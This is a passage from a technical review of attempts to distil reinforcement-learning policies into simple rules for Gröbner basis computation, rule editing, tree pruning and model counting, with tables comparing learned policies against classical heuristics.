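w₁α₁ + w₂α₂ + … + wₙαₙ.

The monomial with the higher weighted degree ranks higher, and a secondary ordering breaks ties. Only the ratios between weights matter, so the weights can be scaled to add up to 1.

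Equal weights rank monomials by ordinary degree, as grevlex does. Grlex, another default, also has equal weights but breaks ties in favour of the larger exponent in the first variable, then the second, and so on. Lex, a third default, compares the exponents of the first variable regardless of degree. It corresponds to a first weight far larger than the second, a second far larger than the third, and so on.

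Many weight vectors lead to the same reduced Gröbner basis. For f₁ = x³ + y² and f₂ = x²y − 1, the basis in the worked example was x³ + y², x²y − 1 and y³ + x. It stays the same as long as x³ outranks y² and y³ outranks x. If the weights add up to 1, both conditions hold when w₁ is between 0.4 and 0.75. Just below 0.4, y² becomes the leading monomial of f₁, and the basis changes to y² + x³, x²y − 1 and x⁵ + y.

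In general, the weight vectors that give the same leading terms form a cone, and the cones for one ideal make up its Gröbner fan. The basis stays the same until the weights cross a wall between cones, which changes the basis and can abruptly change the amount of computation.

The agents' reward comes from F4, a variant of Buchberger's algorithm that reduces many pairs at once as rows of a matrix. If iteration i processes n_P(i) pairs of degree d_P(i) in a matrix with n_M(i) columns, the reward for a run of t iterations is

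−Σ n_M(i) · n_P(i) · ln d_P(i), summed over i = 1, …, t.

For example, an iteration with 200 columns and 10 pairs of degree 6 contributes −200 × 10 × ln 6, or about −3,580. Bunch and colleagues checked the formula on one random ideal by timing 729 weighted orderings in three variables. The improvement in reward over grevlex correlated with running time at r = −0.949, so a better reward nearly always meant a faster run. Every weight in this check was between 30 and 70, but some agents later settled on weight ratios of 1,000 to 1, where the link between reward and time remains unchecked.

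Bunch and colleagues trained the agents with TD3, a reinforcement-learning method for continuous actions in which one network outputs an action and two others estimate its value. The agent receives the current weights and the exponents of all the monomials in the system (its support), and outputs new weights. The program then computes Gröbner bases for ten systems that have the same support but new random coefficients, and averages their rewards. Each agent trains for 10,000 episodes of 25 such steps, which requires computing 2.5 million Gröbner bases.

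After training, the agent proposes a weight vector for each of 100 calibration systems. The program keeps the vector that performs best on the whole batch and tests it on 100,000 new systems. The test doesn't use the network, so explaining the gains for each family of systems means explaining a fixed list of numbers, one per variable.

### Results against defaults and simpler searches

Bunch and colleagues tested five agents on each of four families from computer vision and systems biology. They also ran two searches without a neural network. Random search tries weight vectors at random, while simulated annealing repeatedly changes the current vector and usually keeps the change only if the reward improves. The table gives the average reduction in computation relative to grevlex, with each method's wins and losses weighted by how often they occurred.

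| Family | Variables | TD3 agent | Simulated annealing | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position of two cameras | 3 | 19.1% | 16.5% | 5.9% |
| Locating a point from three views | 3 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Phosphorylation at 14 sites | 2 | 70.8% | 70.7% | 20.3% |
| Wnt signalling model | 19 | 47.8% | 93.4% | 58.0% |

The agent clearly beat both searches only on the camera problem. On phosphorylation, simulated annealing almost equaled it, with a reduction of 70.73% compared with the agent's 70.77%. On the Wnt model, both searches did better than the agent. Annealing beat grevlex on every test system and reduced the cost by 93.42%. The agent beat grevlex on 91.6% of the systems, with an average reduction of 54.64% on those, but raised the cost by 26.4% on the rest.

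Bunch and colleagues acknowledge the Wnt result and attribute it to the difficulty of exploring 19 dimensions. They stress that the agents learn faster, typically reaching a good ordering within 1,000 episodes, whereas annealing often needs thousands. Faster learning helps when each Gröbner basis takes a long time to compute, but it doesn't mean that the ordering found is better.

### Distilling the agents

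For the distillation, Bunch and colleagues generated over 100 synthetic systems in three variables on which the agents outperformed the defaults. The agents beat grevlex on 94.78% of test cases, with an average improvement of 11.70%. The researchers then used a symbolic regression program to search for one formula per weight, with the exponents in the support as inputs. The program selected the formula with the best score for accuracy relative to length from those whose error was within 1.5 times the lowest found.

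The formula for the first weight, with its constants rounded, is

w₁ = 0.0056·x₁₅ / (0.418 − (x₄₂ − x₂₁)·x₁) + 0.329,

where x₁₅ is the fifteenth input number and so on. The other two formulas are about three times as long. Length here is the number of variables, constants and operations.

| Weight | Best constant | Squared error of the constant | Length of the chosen formula | Squared error of the formula | Reduction in error |
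|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.335 | 0.00084 | 13 | 0.00056 | 33% |
| w₂ | 0.334 | 0.00079 | 37 | 0.00033 | 58% |
| w₃ | 0.331 | 0.00088 | 40 | 0.00030 | 66% |

Bunch and colleagues also fitted soft decision trees of depth 3, 4 and 6. The trees had low squared error on the training data but generalised poorly to unseen systems. The formulas did better than the expert orderings on some ideals and worse on others. The paper gives no test figures for either kind of model, so the share of the policy's gain that each recovers is unknown.

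Bunch and colleagues take the failure as evidence that the agents exploit a high-dimensional, nonlinear structure in the Gröbner fan that simple formulas and shallow trees cannot express, and conclude that the task needs deep reinforcement learning. They also noticed that the trees and formulas relied on only a few exponent vectors, and suggest choosing an ordering from a small subset of the monomials. For the formulas, at least, this pattern is weak evidence, because a search that favours short expressions will use few inputs whatever the agents do.

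### Other explanations for the failure

Squared error on the weights is the wrong measure because it doesn't depend on whether the predicted weights give the agent's basis. In the example with f₁ and f₂, suppose the agent's w₁ is 0.41. A program that minimises squared error would choose a prediction of 0.39, with an error of 0.0004, over one of 0.74, with an error of 0.109, which is over 270 times as large. But 0.39 falls on the other side of the wall at 0.4 and gives a different basis, while 0.74 gives exactly the agent's basis.

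The low training error is also weak evidence of a good fit, because predicting the same constant, close to one third, for every system already gives a squared error below 0.001 for each weight. The selected formulas are off by about 0.02 on a typical system, while the weights typically differ from their average by only 0.03. Errors of that size can easily change which variable has the largest weight.

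Some of the variation may also have nothing to do with the systems. On the camera problem, five agents that differed only in their random seed ended with these weights, multiplied by 1,000:

(373, 305, 323), (322, 297, 382), (308, 313, 379), (326, 352, 322), (318, 373, 309).

Their results were nearly identical. In the middle of the range across seeds, the average improvement on wins varied only from 19.3% to 19.7%. But each weight's variance across the five seeds averaged 0.0008, about the same as the variance across all the synthetic systems. If training on the synthetic systems was equally sensitive to the seed, much of the variation the formulas had to predict was random. A formula could choose a good ordering for every system and still have a large squared error.

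The sample of little more than 100 systems is small for models of this kind. The published formulas use inputs numbered up to x₅₃, so each system has at least 53 inputs. A soft decision tree of depth 6 has 63 splits, each with an offset and a weight for every input, which makes over 3,400 adjustable numbers before counting the leaves. Such a tree can fit the training systems almost perfectly without finding any pattern that carries over to new ones.

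The inputs and operations make a readable rule even harder to find. The value of x₁₅ depends on a monomial's position in the list, so reordering the same monomials would change the formula's output. The published formulas contain only arithmetic and powers, with no maximum or comparison, so they could not directly express a rule such as "give the most weight to the variable with the lowest maximum exponent". For future work, Bunch and colleagues propose models that ignore the order of the list, and agents that choose from a fixed vocabulary of geometric conditions.

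### Reading the weights directly

For a fixed family, no distillation is necessary, because the final weight vector is short enough to read. One of the camera agents chose (326, 352, 322). The weighted degree of a monomial with exponents a₁, a₂ and a₃ is then

322 · (a₁ + a₂ + a₃) + 4a₁ + 30a₂.

Up to degree 7, the first part always decides between monomials of different degree. Between monomials of the same degree, the one with the larger a₂ wins, or the one with the larger a₁ if their a₂ are equal. This is grlex with the first two variables swapped. The swap makes no difference on average, since the support is symmetric in these two variables and the coefficients are random.

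The agent's strategy in this case therefore amounts to the default ordering grlex, at least up to degree 7. A direct comparison supports this reading, since across the five seeds the agents beat grlex on 32.2% of systems, tied on 16.1% and lost on 51.6%, and they needed about 1% more computation on average. Switching from grevlex to grlex would recover the whole learned gain.

The phosphorylation agents' choices are even easier to interpret. Three of the five agents chose the weights (1000, 1) for the unknowns s₀, the amount of unmodified substrate, and e, the amount of enzyme. The other two chose (955, 45) and (983, 17). Under all five vectors, s₀ outranks e¹⁴, the highest power of e in the system. With the weights (1000, 1), the ordering is identical to lex until the exponent of e reaches about 1,000, far higher than any exponent in these equations. Lex therefore achieves the same reduction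 of about 70.8%, but Bunch and colleagues compared the agents only with grevlex and grlex.

The equations also show why lex works well here. Both have the form

s₀ · p(e) + a·e + b = 0,

where p is a polynomial of degree 14. Multiplying each equation by the other's p and subtracting removes s₀ and leaves a single polynomial of degree 15 in e. Lex, which ranks every term with s₀ above every term without it, leads the algorithm towards this elimination. A short rule suggests itself: if every equation is linear in one variable, put that variable first. It would need testing on other families.

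The agents' weights on the Wnt model are readable but have no apparent common rule. Three agents each put almost all the weight on a single variable (x₁₉, x₁₇ or x₂, depending on the seed). The resulting ordering compares the exponent of that variable first and then, roughly, the degree in the others. The other two agents spread the weight over several variables. Since simulated annealing found much better orderings, the agents' weights are a poor guide to what makes an ordering good on this model. The annealing weights would be more informative, but the published tables list only the agents' weights.

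In two of the families with a substantial gain, a standard ordering performs about as well as the agent. This weakens the claim that the strategies are too complex for simple rules, but it doesn't provide a rule that works across families, which the formulas were meant to supply.

### Editing rules by measured return

In other work from 2026, a program searches for a rule with a good return (the total reward of a run), not just one that fits a policy's choices. It runs each altered version of the rule and keeps the alteration only if the measured return is good enough.

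Garrido-Merchán applied this to rules in Prolog, a programming language in which a program is a list of logical rules. In the main test, an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a second room. The task has only 16,944 reachable states, so a program can compute the return of any policy exactly. The method has three stages:

1. Record the action that the trained policy rates highest in every reachable state.
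2. Build an ordered list of rules that imitates these actions, where the first rule that applies determines the action.
3. Add, remove or reorder rules, and keep a change only if it raises the exact return by a set margin.

In all 15 runs with fully trained policies, imitation alone produced a list of six rules that reached the best possible return, 0.812. When Garrido-Merchán stopped the policies' training early, imitation gave a typical return of only 0.603, and the list did worse than the policy in 10 of 15 runs. After at most two edits, the list reached the best possible return in 14 runs and 0.811 in the other. It beat the policy in all 15, by 0.101 on average.

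The edited lists matched the policy's preferred action at only about 71% of the steps in the policy's own runs. On the states that the policy reaches by always taking its preferred action, the edits raised disagreement slightly, from 29.2% to 31.5%, so the better rule was less faithful to the policy. Garrido-Merchán describes the result as a repaired program and not a copy. This limits its use as an explanation, because the edited rule shows how to perform the task but not necessarily how the policy performs it.

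A language model can propose the edits instead of a random process. In a small trial, Garrido-Merchán gave three of the weak lists to Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude found a faulty condition that left the agent stuck next to the door without the key, and proposed four changes. All four passed the exact test, and all three lists reached the optimum. Random editing had taken 57 to 98 evaluations per list to do the same.

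A rule list can match a policy's choices in most states and still perform much worse. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, a list of nine rules agreed with the policy on about 90% of states but had a return of only 210, compared with 490 for the policy. With finer thresholds and about 34 rules, the return rose to 473. Ordinary decision trees and a version of VIPER beat the rule lists on this task by more than 75 points on average.

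On a larger key-and-door task, the choice of inputs mattered more than the choice between rules and trees. Garrido-Merchán fitted both on an 8×8 grid and ran them on a 16×16 grid. With inputs such as the direction of the shortest path to the key, the rules had a return of 0.988 and the trees 0.968 and 0.979. Trees given absolute coordinates had a return of zero. The numbered exponents in the formulas for monomial orderings resemble absolute coordinates more than path directions.

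Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, shrink a large imitation tree. Their main method counts how often each node is used, removes the least-used nodes in batches, and runs the pruned tree to measure its reward. If the reward drops too much in one step or falls below an overall floor, the program restores the batch and tries each half separately. For example, if the original tree scores 200, the settings might allow a drop of 10 per step but never a score below 140.

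On a version of LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the initial tree had 1,024 leaves and earned 89.8% of the original policy's reward. A pruned tree with 32 leaves kept 78.4%, but one with 126 leaves kept only 62.1%, so reward did not fall steadily as the tree shrank. Rewards varied between episodes, with standard deviations of 91 to 164, so some pruning steps may have passed or failed by chance. Pruning also starts from a tree that may have already lost much of the policy's reward during imitation. On the walking task Walker2D, the initial tree earned 1,815, less than half the original policy's 3,917.

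ORCAID has a similar aim but mainly imitates the original policy. It divides the states with slanted boundaries, fits a linear formula for the action in each region by squared error, and merges regions that can share a formula. It uses measured return only to decide when to stop refining the model. On Mountain Car, two rules performed as well as the original policy. Across nine control tasks, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found that a lower squared error did not always mean better performance, because small deviations add up over a run.

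They do use return to look for weaknesses in the original policy. For example, in a simulated swimmer, they take a rule for bending in one direction, mirror its condition, and let it override the policy in the mirrored states. If the return rises significantly, the policy has failed to learn the symmetry. The same test could apply to pair selection, where renaming the variables changes the twelve exponents but usually not the problem's difficulty.

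Return-guided editing would suit Buchberger's algorithm because testing a rule is quick. At the speeds that Shafiq and colleagues measured, a program could test 100 edits on 2,000 ideals each in under half an hour. It could start from TrueDegree, add conditions on the exponents, and keep those that reduce the average number of additions. As with the weighted score, the final rule would need a test on new ideals. Comparing its choices with the policy's would show whether the search had found the policy's strategy or a different way to save the same additions.

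## Testing the rule and the policy on other inputs

On random binomials, the TrueDegree rule saves less than a third as many additions as the trained policy it came from. But on polynomials with a few extra terms, the rule needs far fewer additions than the policy.

Peifer and colleagues built such inputs by drawing a binomial from their weighted generator and adding k more terms, where k follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. At λ = 0.1, about one polynomial in ten gets at least one extra term, and at λ = 0.5 about four in ten do. They ran the policy on these inputs without retraining it. Normal was the best classical rule on them. Each figure below is an average over 10,000 ideals.

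| λ | Policy | TrueDegree | Normal | TrueDegree's saving relative to Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,170 | 625 | 872 | 28% |
| 0.3 | 21,600 | 3,138 | 4,693 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 49,600 | 8,436 | 11,400 | 26% |

The policy needed more than four times as many additions as Normal in every row. TrueDegree beat Normal by 19% to 33% at every value of λ that Peifer and colleagues tried, a wider margin than its 11.5% over Degree on binomials. The recovered share is meaningless here because the policy has no gain to recover.

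The policy's averages describe its individual runs poorly, because it beat every classical rule on many ideals and did about as badly as random picking on others. A plot of its results therefore has two peaks. At λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, it even had the best median.

Some of the good runs are on ordinary binomial systems. If a system has ten polynomials, as in training, the chance that none of them gets an extra term is e^(−10λ), which is 37% at λ = 0.1, 14% at λ = 0.2 and under 1% at λ = 0.5. The policy should need about 86 additions on these systems, so to average 4,170 at λ = 0.1 it must average about 6,500 on the others. At λ = 0.2, binomial systems are too few to explain the good median, so the policy must also do well on many systems with extra terms.

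### Why the policy collapses and TrueDegree does not

The network has room for only two terms per polynomial. Peifer's 2021 thesis, as Shafiq and colleagues describe it, handled longer polynomials by passing the network only the first two monomials of each. A binomial and a twelve-term polynomial that begins with the same two monomials therefore produce the same input, although they have very different effects on the run. Reducing by polynomials with more than two terms can also increase the number of terms. For example, reducing x³y by x²y − 1 leaves x, while reducing it by x²y − x − 1 leaves x² + x. Longer polynomials need more reductions, but the policy was trained on binomials, which never grow, so its training did not teach it to avoid this growth.

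A 2024 talk abstract from the International Congress on Mathematical Software (ICMS) also reports that the strategy learned on binomials performs poorly on other inputs. The abstract attributes this to the difficulty of representing polynomials in a form that suits neural networks.

However, the missing terms can't be the whole explanation, because TrueDegree hardly depends on them. The first two monomials of each polynomial determine the degree of the S-polynomial unless the highest remaining terms cancel. For x³y + x² + z and xy³ + y + 1, L has degree 6, and the degree drops by 2 and 3 from the first term to the second. Subtracting the smaller drop gives the S-polynomial degree 6 − 2 = 4, whatever the third terms are.

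The network's twelve inputs therefore contained nearly everything that TrueDegree uses. If the policy had learned TrueDegree, it would have needed roughly 625 additions at λ = 0.1 instead of 4,170. The agreement rates showed that the policy often departs from TrueDegree, and on unfamiliar inputs these departures can make it perform far worse. A rule that copied the policy exactly would have performed just as badly, and TrueDegree does well here because it differs from the policy.

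What the policy does instead may depend on regularities that hold only among random binomials. The lead-only policy keeps most of the gain on binomials. It would be natural to run it on the longer polynomials too, since it has no access to second terms, but Peifer and colleagues report no such run.

The count again omits S-polynomials that a program forms to find their degrees but that elimination later discards. About 250 of these per ideal at λ = 0.1, or about 3,000 at λ = 0.5, would cancel TrueDegree's advantage. On binomials, about 16 would be enough, so the advantage is less fragile here. Nobody has published running times for TrueDegree.

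### Other kinds of binomials

The policy performs much better when the inputs change but remain binomials. Peifer and colleagues trained policies on the weighted generator and on a uniform one, which gives every monomial the same probability. They tested each policy on the other generator's ideals, where it needed at most 6% more additions than a policy trained on that generator. On the 3-20-10 weighted ideals, the policy trained on uniform ones averaged 89.3 additions, keeping 93% of the original policy's gain over Degree.

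Moderate changes to the maximum degree or the number of generators also left the policy's advantage over the best classical rule roughly unchanged, though the advantage shrank on inputs further from the training distribution. Training on a mixture of distributions made the policy 1% to 5% worse on 3-20-10 weighted and 1% to 10% better on other distributions. With five variables, the network needs a longer input and has to be retrained. The retrained policies used 48%, 28% and 11% fewer additions than the best classical rule on three distributions.

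These results rule out the simplest explanation for the policy's collapse on longer polynomials, that it had memorised one distribution, which makes the collapse more informative. We can learn little about TrueDegree from them, because the paper reports its average on binomials only for the 3-20-10 weighted distribution.

### A rule based on the spread of degrees

In June 2026, Shafiq and colleagues took up the idea of choosing by the S-polynomial, which they credited to the 2020 interpretation of the policy. They had been repeating the 2020 experiments with other inputs to the network. Inputs based on Shannon entropy predicted so well that the team tried entropy by itself as a rule.

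The homogeneity entropy of a polynomial, the sum of −pᵢ log₂ pᵢ over the shares pᵢ of its terms at each degree, is higher the more evenly the terms spread over different degrees. For example, x²y + y³ + xz + 1 has two terms of degree 3, one of degree 2 and one of degree 0. The shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the entropy is

1/2 · 1 + 1/4 · 2 + 1/4 · 2 = 1.5.

The entropy is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, when a polynomial's terms have three different degrees. It is 0 when all the terms have the same degree, as in a monomial. The entropy rule picks the S-polynomial with the lowest entropy.

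Shafiq and colleagues describe the rule as an attempt to pick monomials more often and avoid large polynomials, but note that it can't distinguish a monomial from a long homogeneous polynomial. It also doesn't account for how high the degrees are, so it would select x²⁰ + y²⁰ (entropy 0) before x + 1 (entropy 1). TrueDegree would do the opposite, so the entropy rule is not a refinement of it, although both use the S-polynomial. If all the inputs are homogeneous, every S-polynomial has entropy 0, so the tie-break decides every choice and the rule is identical to First.

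They timed the entropy rule against Sugar, Normal and Degree on six sets of 1,000 random systems from a generator like the one in the 2020 test, and stopped any run that reached ten minutes. The middle columns give each classical rule's total time divided by the entropy rule's, counting only the systems that all four rules finished.

| Set | Sugar | Normal | Degree | Systems on which the entropy rule was fastest |
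|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 3 variables, degree up to 20, 10 polynomials, λ = 0.3 | 8.8 | 11.8 | 12.4 | 631 |
| Degree up to 10 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 672 |
| Degree up to 25 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 10.1 | 625 |
| More terms (λ = 0.5) | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 664 |
| 2 to 10 polynomials | 3.6 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 453 |
| 3 to 5 variables | 6.6 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 421 |

The entropy rule performed best on every set, even though its times include the time spent forming the S-polynomials. On the set with up to five variables, it failed to finish 8 systems in time, compared with 37 for Normal, 41 for Degree and 59 for Sugar.

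The size of the advantage is less certain than its existence. On the base set, where a few slow runs make up most of Degree's total time, the entropy rule's median time was 0.007 seconds, more than half of Degree's. The advantage grows from degree 10 to degree 20 but is smaller at degree 25, which only partly supports Shafiq and colleagues' conclusion that it grows with the degree. A clearer pattern is that the advantage shrinks when the polynomials have more terms.

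### Systems from applications

PHCpack, a program that solves polynomial systems numerically, has a collection of test systems from journal articles and practical applications. When Shafiq and colleagues ran the four rules on 94 of them, with rational coefficients and the same ten-minute limit, the ranking changed completely.

| Rule | Systems finished | Total time on the 55 that all four finished | Systems on which it was fastest |
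|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 61 | 3 min 47 s | 10 |
| Degree | 60 | 8 min 4 s | 25 |
| Entropy | 56 | 10 min 59 s | 6 |
| Normal | 57 | 14 min 3 s | 14 |

The entropy rule now took 2.9 times as long as Sugar, whereas on the base set it took about a ninth of Sugar's time. On the 21 systems of medium difficulty, it was faster than Normal and Degree but slower than Sugar, taking 51 seconds in total compared with 112 for Normal, 154 for Degree and 27 for Sugar. Three systems account for about 78% of the time the entropy rule lost to Sugar overall.

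In the problem systems, the entropies were nearly equal, so the weak tie-break, First, decided many of the choices. Sugar breaks ties with Normal. If the entropy rule also used Normal to break ties, part of the reversal could disappear, but Shafiq and colleagues don't test this variant.

Shafiq and colleagues ran two further experiments to look for the cause in the inputs. For the first, they generated 100 artificial systems, each modelled on a PHCpack system. The polynomials had the same number of monomials, the same maximum degree and coefficients of similar size, but the monomials were random, which destroyed any symmetry or other link between the equations. On the 57 systems that all the rules finished, Degree took 10 min 31 s, Sugar 11 min 4 s, the entropy rule 11 min 11 s and Normal 28 min 44 s.

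The entropy rule and Sugar perform equally well on the artificial systems, so the shape of the polynomials is enough to remove the rule's large advantage over Sugar, but not to produce the large disadvantage seen on the real systems. The disadvantage seems to need the algebraic structure that the artificial systems lack, although with so few hard systems, a few slow runs could also shift the totals.

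In the second experiment, Shafiq and colleagues reran the PHCpack systems using arithmetic modulo 32,003, as they had for the random systems, so that the coefficients couldn't grow. All four rules finished more systems, and Sugar was still the fastest in total, at 16 minutes 16 seconds. Normal took 19:17, the entropy rule 23:39 and Degree 25:04. Coefficient growth therefore doesn't explain why Sugar is fastest, although the entropy rule's time fell to 1.5 times Sugar's. This ratio isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, because it covers a larger set of finished systems.

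None of these tests include TrueDegree, but the degree formula suggests that on PHCpack it would often rank pairs just as Degree does, while spending extra time forming S-polynomials. PHCpack polynomials have about 7.5 terms on average. The more terms a polynomial has, the more likely a second term has the same degree as the lead term, which makes the drop zero. TrueDegree's 2020 gains came from polynomials with two or three terms, where large drops are common, so they are unlikely to carry over in full to PHCpack.

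### Policies that receive statistics of the S-polynomial

The November 2026 experiments used the S-polynomial in reinforcement learning again. The success of the retrained 2020 policy already shows that a network can avoid the collapse even if it receives only part of each polynomial. Shafiq and colleagues also trained policies on 17 statistics whose length doesn't depend on how many terms a polynomial has.

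Nine of the statistics summarise the degrees of the terms: highest, lowest, mean, median, range, standard deviation, skewness, kurtosis and entropy. Three more are the leading monomial's degree, the smallest monomial's degree and the difference between them. Two others are the number of terms and the density, which is the number of terms divided by the number of possible monomials up to the polynomial's degree. For example, a five-term polynomial of degree 4 in three variables has density 5/35, or 1/7. The last three describe the coefficients.

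Three of the 17 numbers in the list repeat others, because under grevlex the leading monomial always has the highest degree and the smallest monomial the lowest. The coefficient statistics are hard to interpret because size means little in modular arithmetic. For example, −1 and 32,002 are the same number modulo 32,003.

One version of the policy receives these statistics for the S-polynomial, and the other receives them for both polynomials in the pair. The S-polynomial version can compute TrueDegree because the highest degree is one of its inputs. It can also identify monomials from the number of terms, and it receives the entropy directly. But it can't compute Degree, because the degree of L can't be determined from the S-polynomial. For x¹⁰ − y and x¹⁰ − z, for instance, L has degree 10, but the S-polynomial is z − y.

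The table gives the average amount of computation on 2,000 test ideals per distribution, measured in the unit of the training reward. The labels give the number of variables, the maximum degree and the number of generators. The last column gives results for the S-polynomial policy trained on 3-10-10 and run on the other distributions without further training.

| Distribution | Degree | Normal | Retrained 2020 policy | Pair statistics | S-polynomial statistics | S-polynomial statistics, trained on 3-10-10 |
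|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-5-10 | 64 | 61 | 58 | 59 | 49 | 66 |
| 3-10-3 | 197 | 196 | 233 | 309 | 220 | 188 |
| 3-10-10 | 312 | 278 | 172 | 173 | 148 | – |
| 3-15-10 | 1,322 | 1,176 | 795 | 663 | 642 | 403 |
| 4-5-10 | 182 | 157 | 134 | 137 | 107 | 174 |

On the four distributions with ten generators, the S-polynomial policy needed 24% to 53% less work than Degree, without access to the only quantity that Degree uses. On binomials, the lead-only policy achieved most of its gain without access to the S-polynomial. Good choices of pairs evidently don't depend on a single source of information, so it is risky to infer a policy's strategy from its success with a given input.

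All the policies trained on 3-10-3 did worse than Normal. In the transfer test, however, the S-polynomial policy trained on 3-10-10 averaged 188 on 3-10-3, significantly better than Normal's 196. Training on 3-10-3 therefore failed to find a better strategy that existed, which casts doubt on the explanation that the short queue offers too little choice. Training may have received too little useful feedback because there were so few pairs to compare.

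Something similar happened on 3-15-10, where the policy trained on lower degrees needed 37% less work than the one trained on 3-15-10 itself. The work required there varies enormously between ideals, which probably makes training noisy. In the other two cases, 3-5-10 and 4-5-10, the transferred policy did slightly worse than Normal. Shafiq and colleagues suggest that lower-degree polynomials produce statistics outside the range in the policy's training data. The 2020 network couldn't have been transferred to four variables, because its input length depends on the number of variables.

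These results make the recovered share harder to interpret, because the learned gain depends on which policy the rule is meant to explain. On 3-15-10, the gain over Normal is 534 for the policy trained there and 773 for the transferred policy. A rule with an average cost of 900 would recover 52% of the first gain and 36% of the second.

The policy's savings in work reduce running time only on harder inputs. The S-polynomial policy took 61 seconds to process all 2,000 ideals on 3-15-10, compared with 97 for Normal, and it was also faster on 3-10-10. Normal was faster on the other three distributions. On 4-5-10, the policy took 7.2 seconds and Normal took 6.1, even though the policy needed 32% less work. A hand-written rule would avoid the time spent running the network, but not the time spent forming S-polynomials.

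### The comparison that is missing

Neither 2026 paper includes TrueDegree in its results tables, and the November paper doesn't test the entropy rule alongside its policies, although they take entropy as an input. It is therefore unknown how much of the learned gain either rule would recover on general polynomials.

The 2020 and June results can't be combined to rank TrueDegree and the entropy rule. At λ = 0.3 and degree up to 20, Normal needed 1.5 times as many additions as TrueDegree, and on similar systems it took 11.8 times as long as the entropy rule. But the first ratio is of additions and the second is of running times, and an addition takes longer when the polynomials are long. The entropy rule could be much better than TrueDegree, or the two could be close.

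If TrueDegree's saving of 19% to 33% relative to Normal also held on 3-10-10, its average cost there would be between 186 and 225. It would then recover 41% to 71% of the S-polynomial policy's gain over Normal, or 50% to 87% of the retrained 2020 policy's smaller gain. Both ranges lie above the 31% that TrueDegree recovers on binomials, where the baseline was Degree. This is a rough estimate, and it assumes that a saving measured at degree up to 20 carries over to degree up to 10, which nobody has checked. Checking would not take long, because Normal gets through all five November test sets, 10,000 ideals in total, in 137 seconds.

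## How the same test came out in other problems

Researchers have also looked for simple rules behind learned strategies in model counting, a geometric algorithm and a simulated market. They did not always run the rules they found, and when they did, they measured the gains against very different baselines.

### Counting the solutions of a logical formula

Model counting asks how many ways of assigning true or false to the variables of a logical formula make the whole formula true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause is a list of literals (variables or their negations), at least one of which must hold. For example:

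(x₁ or not x₄) and (not x₁ or not x₂) and (x₃ or x₅).

The last clause shares no variables with the other two, so a program can count the two parts separately and multiply the results. The last clause alone has 3 solutions. For the first two clauses, the program branches by picking a variable, counting the solutions with that variable true and with it false, and adding the two numbers. If it picks x₁, setting x₁ to true forces x₂ to be false and leaves x₄ free, which gives 2 solutions. Setting x₁ to false forces x₄ to be false and leaves x₂ free, which gives 2 more, so one decision is enough. If the program picks x₄ instead, setting it to false leaves the second clause open, and the program has to branch again. Either choice gives 4 solutions, so the whole formula has 4 × 3 = 12.

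The choice of branching variable changes the amount of work but not the answer, as with the order of pairs in Buchberger's algorithm. SharpSAT, an established exact counter, scores each variable by how often it appears in the current formula and by its part in earlier conflicts, which are dead ends with no solutions. In *Learning Branching Heuristics for Propositional Model Counting*, Vaezipoor, Lederman and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to choose the variable instead, and named the resulting solver Neuro#. The network's input is a graph that links each literal to the clauses containing it. Training rewarded the network for solving formulas in few branching decisions.

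They trained a separate policy for each family of problems on small formulas, then tested it on small formulas as well as larger ones, without retraining. The table gives the average number of decisions for some of these tests, with every run capped at 100,000.

| Problem | SharpSAT | Neuro# | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton 9, 20 cells, 20 steps (training size) | 370 | 184 | 50% |
| Automaton 9, 40 cells, 40 steps | 53,349 | 42,325 | 21% |
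| Automaton 35, 348 cells, 280 steps | 33,820 | 2,938 | 91% |
| Automaton 49, 348 cells, 280 steps | 37,345 | 2,671 | 93% |
| Grid world, 5 moves (training size) | 195 | 66 | 66% |
| Grid world, 12 moves | 93,093 | 1,320 | 99% |

### Heat maps of the policy's choices

The automata in the table are cellular automata. Each has a row of cells that are on or off, and a fixed recipe that computes the next row from the current one. Writing each new row below the last produces a grid. The task is to count the top rows that lead to a given bottom row. Each cell is one variable in the formula, so one can draw the policy's choices on the grid.

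Vaezipoor and colleagues conjectured that the policy would start from the known bottom row and work upwards, as a person would. They coloured each cell by how early the solver branched on it, averaged over the dataset. The heat maps showed that the policy, unlike SharpSAT, branched earlier on the lower rows. The trend was clear for automaton 9 but weaker for automata 35 and 49, where simplification before the first decision had already broken the problem into small separate pieces. A map of a larger problem for automaton 35 showed the trend more clearly.

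In the maps, the policy resembles a bottom-up rule. Neither the paper nor its appendices report a run in which such a rule makes the choices, so the share of the gain it would recover is unknown. The appendices do include two untrained controls on automaton 35 at training size. Picking literals at random took 867 decisions on average and a network with random weights took 740, compared with 353 for SharpSAT and 198 for the trained policy. These controls show that the gain depends on training, but not that it comes from working upwards.

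The sizes of the gains give the conjecture little support. On the larger problems, the policy saves least on automaton 9, where the main heat maps show the bottom-up order most clearly. There may be less to save on automaton 9, since its formulas don't split into small pieces at the start.

The network's design also limits what the rule could be. The policy receives no row numbers on the automata. It exchanges information between neighbouring literals and clauses only twice before scoring, so a literal's score depends on a small neighbourhood in the formula. If the policy moves upwards, it must be responding to something local, such as clauses that the known cells have already shortened. A preference for variables in short clauses could produce a similar heat map to a preference for low rows. The two rules would differ wherever simplification has fixed cells higher up, and running each alone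 would show which saves more.

Vaezipoor and colleagues also found that, on one of the larger sets for automaton 49, the policy ran into fewer conflicts than SharpSAT's built-in rule and reused stored counts for larger pieces of the formula, which saves more work each time. These measurements help explain why the policy's choices save decisions, but many different rules could have the same effects.

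### A policy that sees only the time step

In the grid-world problems, an agent moves at random on a grid that contains lava and other kinds of squares. The task is to count the paths of a given length that never touch lava. Software translates each problem into a state machine, then a circuit, then a formula. This adds many new variables, so there is no simple picture on which to draw the policy's choices.

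The translation also discards which time step each variable belongs to. Vaezipoor and colleagues restored this information as an extra input to the network. They then compared three versions of the policy on the 12-move problems, one with only the graph, one with only the time step, and one with both. They concluded that most of the improvement over SharpSAT came from the time step.

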